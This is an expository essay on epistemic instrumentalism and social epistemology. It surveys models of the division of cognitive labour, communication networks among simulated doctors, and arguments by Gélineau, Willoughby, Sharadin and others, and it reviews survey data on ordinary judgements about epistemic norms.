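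Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed and that the chemists can estimate their chances. He also points out that prizes may fail if a method needs many workers before it produces anything, because nobody gains by being the first to switch. According to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon argue that the model behaves quite differently if we slightly weaken two of its main assumptions. Their criticism applies to the claim that rewards for priority would produce the best division of effort, but not to the simpler claim that a community can benefit from dividing its effort.

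### Doctors who know too much about each other's results

Kitcher's chemists already know how promising each method is, but the simulated researchers in Zollman's *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007) have to find out as they go. We can think of them as doctors with an established drug that works half the time and a new one that, unknown to them, works slightly more often. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug, prescribes whichever drug seems better, and then updates on the results, including those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

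Zollman compared networks in which every doctor sees all the results with sparser ones, such as a ring in which each doctor hears from only two colleagues. The well-connected doctors agreed sooner, but they were more likely to agree on the wrong drug. When they all see an unlucky run of results with the new drug, they can all abandon it at once, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. In a ring, some doctors don't hear about the bad results in time to be put off, so they keep prescribing the new drug and may eventually convince the others.

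Every doctor in the simulation believes what the available evidence supports, yet the group does better if some of that evidence doesn't reach them. This is awkward for the view that a community's interest lies in having well-informed members.

Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) tested how far this result extends in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* Zollman had set the new drug's success rate at 50.1 per cent, barely better than the old one's. Rosenstock and colleagues varied this rate, the number of patients and the number of doctors, running at least 10,000 simulations for each setting. With six doctors who each treated 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage was only about 2 percentage points when the new drug worked 51 per cent of the time, and it practically disappeared at 53 per cent or more.

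Larger groups also had little to gain from restricting communication. When 100 doctors compared drugs that worked 50 and 50.1 per cent of the time, the fully connected group found the better drug in 99.12 per cent of simulations and the ring in all of them, but the connected group took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977. Sparse networks helped noticeably only when the problem was hard because the drugs were similar and there were few doctors and little data. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that a real community seldom knows beforehand how hard its problem is, and that it would usually do better to recruit more researchers or collect more data than to restrict communication.

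This greatly weakens the case for withholding information from scientists, but it doesn't remove the conflict in principle. On a hard enough problem, a small group may still do worse if all its members follow all the evidence.

### Methods that work alone and methods that work together

In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) proved that methods that work for individuals can fail for groups, and vice versa. The researchers in their model repeatedly choose which theory to test, and see their own results and their neighbours'. A method works for a lone researcher if her probability of testing the best theory approaches 1 over time. A set of methods works for a group if the same is true of everyone in any connected network that uses all the methods in the set and no others.

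A method that works well for a lone researcher can fail in a group. Suppose a researcher usually tests the theory with the best record so far, but in round *n* picks a theory at random with probability 1/*n*. She experiments less and less but never stops, so a good theory that started badly will get another chance. Now suppose that she experiments less when colleagues supply more of her data, and that with two colleagues the probability falls to 1/*n*³. In the tenth round, her chance of picking at random would be one in ten if she were alone but one in a thousand in the group. However long she works in the group, she can expect to pick at random at most about 1.2 times. If her colleagues do the same, all three may settle on an inferior theory and never leave it.

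Some stubbornness that would be a fault in a lone researcher can also be useful in a group. Suppose each researcher usually tests the theory with the best record but now and then tests a personal favourite. One of them working alone might never give the best theory a fair trial. But if every theory is somebody's favourite, someone will always keep testing the best one, and its good results will eventually spread to everyone.

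These theorems concern the very long run and give no estimate of how long that is. They also assume that the network never changes. But Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also proved a result that should reassure a social instrumentalist. If every member of a group uses a method that would lead her to the best theory whatever her colleagues do, the group will reach it too. So a community that can find such methods need not choose between good individual methods and good collective ones.

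More recent work has identified more individual faults that can help a group. Zollman's 2025 review cites models in which groups benefit when their members have unreasonably strong initial opinions, ignore some colleagues, or are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already thinks. In each model, the fault keeps people from agreeing too early. The benefit again appears only in hard problems. The faults slow a group down, and some are likely to divide it into camps that never agree. Several laboratory experiments also found that limiting the information people share can improve a group's search for solutions.

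### Believing a theory and working on it

A natural reply for social instrumentalists is that these models bear on what to work on or share, while the rule about evidence concerns what to believe. A geologist who thinks an unpopular theory is probably false can still spend years on it because somebody ought to check. A community could therefore get all the variety it needs by dividing the labour, and still expect everyone to believe what the evidence supports.

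This fits two of the models very well. Kitcher's prize-seekers all agree about which method is better, but some use the other one anyway. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues say they model what researchers do, not their psychological states. They defend this choice by imagining a scientist who tests every theory in turn forever. She would learn which was best but go on testing the others just as often, so her correct beliefs would not improve her research.

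Zollman's doctors are a harder case, because they always prescribe the drug they believe in and so try different drugs only if they hold different beliefs. In later simulations by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, which Rosenstock and colleagues discuss, agents sometimes try the option that looks worse, so their actions can vary even when their beliefs don't. The ring still did better than the fully connected group when agents seldom did this, but the fully connected group did better when they did it often. So restricting information was a substitute for experimenting, and a group whose members experiment enough benefits from having everyone well informed.

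Kitcher anticipated the reply but was not satisfied with it. He argued that someone who wants true beliefs should also work on the better-supported theory, since working on a theory that is likely to be false will probably produce more falsehoods. Working on a theory one thinks inferior makes sense only when others are working on the better one. But this is no objection to a social instrumentalist, who is already thinking about people who divide up their inquiries and share the results.

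A more serious doubt is whether people can work wholeheartedly on a theory they don't believe. Kitcher remarks that a member of the community may have to pursue "(or even believe)" an inferior theory. Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston long after most chemists had given it up. Alexander du Toit kept arguing that the continents move when geophysical calculations seemed to rule it out, and he turned out to be right. It is hard to imagine either of them working so persistently on a theory he thought had a one-in-twenty chance of being true.

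Gélineau gives an example in which confidence is useful. A pharmaceutical company wants to develop a drug for an autoimmune disorder. Better-funded companies with more distinguished scientists have failed, so its researchers have strong evidence that they will fail too. But they are much more likely to succeed if they are confident. Social instrumentalists seem to have to say that the researchers ought to ignore the evidence.

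The company could avoid some of the conflict by encouraging researchers to believe "this is worth trying", which may be true and well supported even when "we will succeed" is not. Kitcher's model suggests that good pay and a chance of fame will keep people working on long shots. Patients deciding whether to wait for the drug, and investors judging its prospects, also need the researchers' answers to reflect the evidence. So a community has good reason to prefer the rule "believe the evidence, and work on whatever needs doing" to one that tells some people to be overconfident. But if nothing could replace sincere confidence, and the drug were important enough, the community's interest would favour the unsupported belief.

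The distinction between belief and pursuit also creates a difficulty for social instrumentalists. If people can do everything the community needs while believing something else, the community's interest gives them no reason to believe what the evidence supports. Gélineau illustrates this with Mr Martin, a biology teacher who privately thinks that God created the world as Genesis describes. He knows the evidence for evolution, teaches it accurately and never mentions his own view. Philosophers would say that he accepts the theory of evolution, or treats it as true for certain purposes, without believing it. His students learn as much as they would from a teacher who believed it. Most people would still say that he isn't believing as he should.

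Social instrumentalists can answer that people who often accept things without believing them will lose the habit of responding to evidence. To block this reply, Gélineau imagines a scientist who gives people a drug that makes them accept what the evidence supports without believing it, and later returns them to normal. Social instrumentalists can also say that the community's actual rule concerns belief, so Mr Martin has broken it whether or not he does any harm. Gélineau replies that a different community might have a rule that allowed acceptance in place of belief, and that Mr Martin would have done nothing wrong there.

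That consequence seems easier to accept than the one about the cosmology community. A community would have trouble keeping to such a rule, because nobody can tell how long someone who doesn't believe a proposition will keep acting as if it were true. Rules about belief are useful partly because most people can't keep up Mr Martin's pretence. If a community's members could, it is less obvious that they would be wrong to let one another pretend.

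### A survivor with nobody to inform

Mr Martin has students, but Gélineau's Jan lives alone on a desert island so safe and fertile that he hardly has to work. He passes the time by tossing a coin, and 99 of his 100 tosses have landed heads. Jan wonders whether the coin is fair, decides that it is, and goes on tossing. He is obviously making a mistake, but no community depends on his word, and nobody can criticise him or trust him less.

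Dyke, whom Gélineau quotes, says that a last human survivor has practical reasons to form accurate beliefs but no distinctively epistemic ones. Hannon and Woodard could say roughly the same of the castaway. Practical reasons explain what is wrong with most careless beliefs a survivor might have, but not what is wrong with Jan's, because nothing he wants depends on whether the coin is fair, and Gélineau stipulates that this lapse won't damage his habits of belief.

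Social instrumentalists could say that Jan is breaking a norm that has outlasted its function. If he grew up among other people, he probably internalised the rule about evidence, and might feel foolish if he looked at his tally again. Similarly, someone who learned table manners as a child may keep them when eating alone. But this explains only why Jan might feel bound. His belief about the coin would seem just as bad if he had never learned the rule.

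Social instrumentalists could also appeal to general human needs, since members of Jan's species usually depend on one another and the rule suits them. But Hannon and Woodard's norms bind only people whom others can hold to account. We might stretch this to cover a castaway whom a ship could rescue next week, but hardly the last person who will ever live. Social instrumentalists then have to say that Jan breaks no norm that binds him and that we judge him by our own.

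Gélineau objects that this gives up the main attraction of the view. People turned to social instrumentalism because individual instrumentalism couldn't accommodate the judgement that Max ought to believe the spoiler whatever he wants. The judgement about Jan seems the same kind, and social instrumentalists are now explaining it away. They can answer that the cases differ because Max has colleagues who might rely on him and Jan has nobody. But if our habit of applying our own rules is enough to explain why we criticise Jan, it could also explain why we criticise Max, whether or not anyone relies on him.

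## Whether individual usefulness is explanation enough

If people criticise Jan out of habit, the habit may have nothing to do with a community's interests. They have found all their lives that following the evidence helps them and nearly everyone else get what they want, and that alone might be enough to make them treat evidence as binding on everybody. An instrumentalist who takes this line need not find a benefit in every case. They can say that some imaginary believers have no reason to follow the evidence, and that people who judge otherwise are making an understandable mistake. Philosophers call this kind of explanation an error theory.

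### A goal that serves most other goals

Willoughby begins with health. Some people want to be healthy for its own sake, but anyone who wants to have a career, find a loving relationship or dance the lambada will do better if they are healthy. Willoughby says that these people have health as an embedded goal, meaning one that promotes many of their other goals, whether or not they think about it. If you want to go for a walk, you have a reason to put on sunscreen, and you lose that reason if you decide to watch television instead. Your reason to look after your health is steadier because health helps you get many of the other things you want.

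Gathering resources is a more deeply embedded goal than making money. Money is useful for almost anything today, but it would have been useless to a prehistoric toolmaker, who still needed to gather resources. Willoughby argues that following epistemic norms is among the most deeply embedded goals, since any creature that uses beliefs to pursue various goals would have that goal, even on another planet.

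The benefits of following the evidence include those that universal instrumentalists relied on, such as good habits and the chance that a fact will matter later. Willoughby adds that people want others to trust their judgement, and want to deserve that trust. Ignoring the evidence is also often harder than following it, as you can see by trying to believe that you are not reading. Willoughby concedes that people can ignore evidence about politics or religion with few consequences, but someone who denied that there were cars on the road would soon face worse ones.

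None of these benefits is present in every case. A universal instrumentalist has to defend a chosen benefit against every counterexample, but Willoughby needs only enough benefits, in enough cases, to keep up a steady pressure. Willoughby compares this contrast to the one between particle physics and statistical mechanics, since a gas presses steadily on the walls of its container although each molecule moves erratically.

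People can also have embedded goals they have never thought of. A child playing a first game of chess may not know that castling exists, but the child wants to win and castling early helps, so castling is one of the child's embedded goals. This helps Willoughby answer an objection from Mathew Lockard, who argued that you can't want true beliefs unless you have concepts such as belief and truth, but that young children and some animals seem to have rational and irrational beliefs without those concepts. On Willoughby's view, they needn't want true beliefs, because true beliefs help them get what they do want.

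Willoughby's account also explains the case of people who live alone better than social instrumentalism does. The castaway who needs fresh water has many goals that careful belief would serve, whether or not anyone can hold her to account. Even Jan has to eat and avoid hurting himself.

Jan's coin is a harder case, because Gélineau stipulates that a mistake about it will do him no harm. If the embedded goal gives Jan a reason anyway, then he has a reason to stick to a policy when it does nothing for him. Willoughby made this same objection to instrumentalists who appealed to rules. If Jan has a reason only because any lapse might do a little damage, it is about as weak as your reason to take one particular walk. Kelly, however, thought his reason to believe that Russell was left-handed was a strong one. Willoughby could say that people overestimate such reasons in trivial cases, just as they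 imagine them in strange ones. But trivial cases are common, so people would be making this mistake all the time.

### Why people would overlook the exceptions

Even a deeply embedded goal has exceptions. Someone in constant agony who wants only for it to end may have no reason to look after their health. But when people say that you should exercise, they don't usually add "if you want to be healthy", and they make children eat vegetables without asking what the children want. Willoughby thinks they are using a rule of thumb that is so rarely wrong that it isn't worth checking. They treat evidence the same way, even when philosophers invent a case that really is an exception.

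Willoughby discusses an idealised Max whose only goal is to believe that his favourite character survives. Willoughby thinks this Max has no epistemic reason to believe either his colleague or the opposite, and is neither epistemically rational nor irrational. We can still assess him as if he had ordinary goals, and say that he didn't follow the norms, but Willoughby denies that this matters in itself. Willoughby also has no strong feeling about whether epistemic norms bind a brain that appears by chance in empty space, with no body and none of our goals, but would bet that they don't.

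Most philosophers judge that even this Max has epistemic reasons. Willoughby gives little weight to judgements about such strange cases, and adds that we should expect some of our judgements to be wrong because we acquired them through biological and cultural evolution and our own haphazard learning. The mistake also does little practical harm, since nobody meets this Max. Non-instrumentalists have to add a second source of authority that is redundant in almost every real case, and Willoughby shares Cowie's suspicion of the coincidence between the two sources.

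A rule of thumb is more harmful when someone has a lot to lose by following it. Suppose that following the evidence automatically is good for you in 990 cases out of 1,000 and loses you 5 units in each of the other ten, a total loss of 50. If checking whether a case is an exception takes 0.1 units of effort, checking every time takes 100, so you do better never to check. But if one of the ten exceptions would lose you a marriage worth 500 units, the total loss rises to 545, and checking every time is worth the effort.

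This assumes that you always recognise an exception correctly. If asking also tempted you to ignore evidence you needed on 30 occasions, at 20 units each, you would lose 600 on top of the 100, and it would again be better never to ask. An individual instrumentalist can therefore explain why sensible people refuse to make exceptions for themselves, but only by supposing that those people are bad at recognising exceptions, which seems true of people in Alexei's position.

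### Black swans

Sharadin sets out the puzzle as three claims that can't all be true:

1. The reason to believe in accord with the evidence is a reason for everyone.
2. It is an instrumental reason.
3. Instrumental reasons are never reasons for everyone.

Non-instrumentalists reject claim 2, universal instrumentalists reject claim 3, and Sharadin rejects claim 1. Sharadin argues against universal instrumentalists by imagining waking up convinced, for no reason, that it rained in Paris on Napoleon's twenty-second birthday. A few minutes later a colleague proves that it didn't. In the meantime Sharadin wanted only coffee, and it is hard to see how a true belief about the weather in Paris would have helped satisfy that desire.

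Sharadin nevertheless thinks that universal instrumentalists were right about a lot. People want the truth about many subjects, and many true beliefs help them get other things they want, so they nearly always have a reason to follow the evidence. On this view, everyday claims that somebody's belief is irrational are mostly true, so Sharadin isn't treating talk about epistemic reasons as a useful fiction. People go too far only in supposing that they always have such reasons.

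It is less obvious why people would go on denying that there are black swans when a philosopher shows them one. Sharadin gives two answers and finds one more decisive, that an apparent exception usually turns out to be an ordinary case with an unnoticed benefit, so people are wise to be suspicious. This fits awkwardly with the Napoleon example, where Sharadin is confident that there is no hidden benefit. The example is also fairly ordinary. If a passing belief about the weather can be an exception, exceptions may be much more common than the comparison with black swans suggests.

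Sharadin's other answer relies on Dogramaci's idea that epistemic criticism helps people coordinate on shared rules. When we call a belief rational, we suggest that it would be rational for anyone with the same evidence. If we made exceptions for people with unusual goals, the word would stop conveying this. Sharadin follows Dogramaci in saying that the coordination serves collective goals. So although individual goals explain why people have epistemic reasons on Sharadin's view, collective goals help explain why we won't admit that people sometimes lack them.

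Sharadin later defended the more cautious view that wherever there is an epistemic reason there is also an instrumental one, without saying whether the two are the same. Willoughby objects that this avoids the question most philosophers in the debate want to answer.

### Beliefs that people can't choose

Scott, in *Should epistemic instrumentalists be more social?* (2023), separates the problem of indifference from the problem of avoidance and uses the idea that belief isn't voluntary to answer both. If someone offered you a thousand pounds to believe that Paris is in Spain, you couldn't earn the money just by deciding to believe it.

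This idea could help an instrumentalist account for subjects people don't care about, because it removes the choice that makes Kelly's case look puzzling. Once Kelly has read that Russell was left-handed, he will believe it, whether or not the belief serves any of his goals. The instrumentalist can say that a general tendency to respond to evidence is useful, and that people can't turn it off for subjects that bore them. But this explains only why Kelly *will* believe it, and he claimed to have a strong reason to believe it. It also doesn't help with the person who picks a number for how many blades of grass are in Central Park.

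The idea that people can't choose what to believe also supports the view that, in an avoidance case, Alexei's marriage is a reason to make himself believe in Anna but not a reason to believe in her. This would explain why we ignore the marriage when we assess his belief. If people can't choose their beliefs, they would also find it hard to be careful only where it benefits them, which gives some support to McGrath's doubt about whether they can. It can't be impossible, though, because Alexei succeeds in convincing himself.

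Scott also argues that social instrumentalism doesn't solve Kelly's problem any better, and that it loses what made instrumentalism attractive. Instrumentalism appealed partly because it is easy to see why people should care about the means to their own ends. Dyke has to explain why they should care about their community's ends, and Hannon and Woodard give up the claim that everyone has a reason to follow epistemic norms. The objection is weaker for those drawn to instrumentalism by its naturalism, because scientists can investigate what helps a community just as they can investigate what helps a person.

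### Two surveys of ordinary judgement

Willoughby says it would be worth testing how uniform the judgement about cases like Max's is. Müller and Díaz tested cases of indifference on paid online participants from the United States, 189 in their first survey and 301 different people in their second. Each participant read one of three stories about a woman who comes across a fact she doesn't care about. In one, an excited friend tells Nancy that the official drink of Delaware is milk. In another, Francine walks past a sign saying that a family called Wagner gave the city a certain tree. In the third, Romy overhears two strangers settling a bet about the 323rd entry in the telephone directory of Wichita, Kansas, which turns out to be the philosopher Alfred Jules Ayer.

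Participants first said whether four statements about the woman were true. Kelly would call the first three false and the fourth true, but many people disagreed:

| Statement about the woman | Disagreed with Kelly, first survey (of 189) | Disagreed with Kelly, second survey (of 301) |
|---|---|---|
| She is interested in the truth about the fact | 13 | 20 |
| She prefers true beliefs about it to false ones | 69 | 106 |
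| She has other goals that a true belief about it would promote | 24 | 61 |
| She has reliable information about it | 50 | 65 |

Müller and Díaz left out anyone who disagreed with Kelly about the character's interest, preference or information, but kept people who thought she had other goals at stake, since many instrumentalists think so too. This left 88 people in the first survey and 152 in the second. They rated whether she ought to believe the fact from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The average rating was 5.50 in the first survey and 5.63 in the second, and ratings did not differ significantly between stories. In the first survey, people agreed even more strongly that the belief was appropriate, with an average of 6.00.

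The published article repeats an inconsistency from Müller and Díaz's preprint. Both versions report that 174 of the 301 people in the second survey failed the three questions used for exclusion, but that would leave 127 people, not 152. The 174 probably comes from an earlier analysis that excluded people over all four questions. Müller and Díaz say they changed this at a reviewer's suggestion, and that it didn't affect which results were significant. The tables fit the new samples of 88 and 152, but the tests in the footnotes fit the old ones of 80 and 127.

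The people in the smaller samples apparently accepted everything Kelly stipulates, including that the woman had no other goal that a true belief would promote. Their averages were still 5.44 and 5.64, almost the same as before. So a suspected hidden benefit isn't the only reason people agree that she ought to believe, contrary to what Sharadin's preferred answer would suggest.

Participants also rated statements representing the rival explanations. The table gives each statement's average rating and its correlation with the judgement that the woman ought to believe.

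| Explanation | Average, first survey | Correlation, first survey | Average, second survey | Correlation, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She should prefer to follow the available information | 4.99 | 0.55 | 4.70 | 0.39 |
| Social explanation (worded differently in each survey) | 5.69 | 0.37 | 4.05 | 0.14 |
| Ignoring the information could lead her to bad decisions | 4.32 | 0.05 | not asked | not asked |
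| Ignoring it could lead her to other false beliefs | 3.93 | 0.13 | not asked | not asked |
| It is simply a fact that she ought to follow it | 4.39 | 0.38 | 4.82 | 0.27 |

When Müller and Díaz considered all the statements together, only the one about what she should prefer predicted the judgement, and non-instrumentalists could agree with that statement too. Müller and Díaz reply that participants agreed less with the claim that following the information is simply a fact about what she ought to do. That is true of the first survey, but in the second, participants agreed with that claim slightly more.

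The social explanation did worse in the second survey, but Müller and Díaz had changed the statement. The first version said that it is valuable for members of our community to be able to trust one another's testimony. People who agreed with it were more likely to say that the woman ought to believe, and in the footnoted tests their agreement also helped to predict whether they thought her belief was appropriate and whether she had reasons for it. Müller and Díaz decided that trusting what others say is different from believing the evidence oneself, so the second version said that the woman's social group values members who believe in line with the information. Nobody who had read about Nancy and Delaware could know what her social group values, and the average of 4.05 suggests that most people had no opinion.

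Correlations like these can't show why people make a judgement. Someone who already thinks that Nancy ought to believe her friend may infer that she should prefer to follow the evidence, and some people may agree with most statements. The explanation may also be one that people wouldn't recognise. Hannon and Woodard suggest that epistemic norms work partly because people don't think about their purpose, so the judgement could have a social origin without any correlation appearing in a survey. Willoughby's rule of thumb would be just as hard to detect, since people who use it don't consider whether a particular belief is useful. Müller and Díaz set error theories aside without testing them. A more direct test would be to ask people about stories in which health or money would do the character no good, and see whether they make exceptions there that they don't make for evidence.

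### Criticising other people

Both accounts have to explain why people criticise one another's beliefs as well as their own. Willoughby thinks the usefulness of epistemic norms is enough to explain why people keep track of who follows them and respect those who do. You rely on your doctor and your neighbours, so you want them to follow the evidence, and this goal is as much your own as getting a pay rise. You might also criticise somebody for their own sake, as you might tell a friend to see a dentist.

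People can decline advice that is only for their own good. Alexei's critics don't seem to be offering him that kind of advice, since they may know that his belief is saving his marriage. Dyke's challenge about epistemic blame is hard to meet if criticism is advice of this kind. More plausibly, people criticise him because they depend on what others believe. But one person's complaint won't make a whole town more careful, so the explanation also needs the shared enforcement and upbringing that Hannon and Woodard describe. The individual instrumentalist has then accepted most of the social account of criticism, while still holding that any reason Alexei has to follow the evidence comes from his own goals. Hannon and Woodard can agree with that, because they never claimed that the norm gives him a reason.

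The individual account does better at explaining why the criticism ignores his marriage. You can call a cake unhealthy without denying that it is delicious. Similarly, Willoughby distinguishes epistemic reasons from other practical ones, so somebody who calls Alexei's belief irrational may be assessing it only by the embedded goal of following the evidence. Because he has the usual range of other goals, he does have an epistemic reason to believe the letters, and the critic is not mistaken about him. Whether the marriage outweighs that reason is a separate question. This is compatible with the social explanation, on which hearers rely on his beliefs whatever he wants.

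Willoughby has a harder time explaining why other useful habits don't feel equally binding. Gathering resources is deeply embedded on Willoughby's own account, but a woman who gives away nearly everything she owns because she wants a simple life hasn't broken a rule that binds her regardless of her goals. Her friends may think she is foolish, then accept her explanation. If people feel bound by evidence because following it is almost always useful, they should feel nearly as bound to acquire things. Willoughby could reply that people have learned to make exceptions about possessions because they often meet someone content with little, but they almost never meet someone with no use for evidence.

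People tend to judge bad habits more harshly when they affect others, which gives the social account some support. Handwashing and flossing are both good for almost anybody, but people object much more to a cook who doesn't wash his hands than to one who doesn't floss, because other people have to eat the food. The pattern isn't perfect, since we also call it irrational to want to catch a train and not leave in time, even if nobody else is waiting. But the social account offers a reason why people resent carelessness about evidence in others, and Willoughby's comparison with health doesn't.

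### How social epistemology has to be

Hannon and Woodard conclude that we need a truly social epistemology. At its most modest, this could mean that people get much of what they know from one another, so epistemologists ought to study testimony, trust and expertise. Everyone in this dispute can accept that. Kelly could still hold that evidence has an authority of its own, and Willoughby could still trace that authority to each person's goals.

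A stronger claim is that epistemic norms have a social function, such as making testimony reliable. This too could be true if the individual explanation succeeds. Willoughby counts other people's trust among the benefits of following the norms, and Sharadin uses Dogramaci's account of coordination to explain why people refuse to make exceptions. The social function would help explain why people teach the norms and criticise those who break them, but it would not itself give anyone a reason to follow them.

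The strongest claim is that the authority of the norms is itself social. If "authority" means that people have reasons to comply, the individual explanation would leave this claim unsupported, because people's own goals would supply any reasons there are, and the error theory would explain why there seem to be more. A social source of reasons could also exist, but it would face Willoughby's objection to non-instrumentalists, that such a source adds nothing in almost every real case.

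Even if the individual explanation succeeded, it would not refute Hannon and Woodard's version of the claim, which is about when people can properly hold one another to the norms, not about reasons. Willoughby and Hannon and Woodard would then disagree about someone like the idealised Max. If he lived in an ordinary community, Hannon and Woodard could say that his colleagues are right to criticise his belief. Willoughby would say that his colleagues can point out which norm he has broken, but that breaking it doesn't matter in itself.
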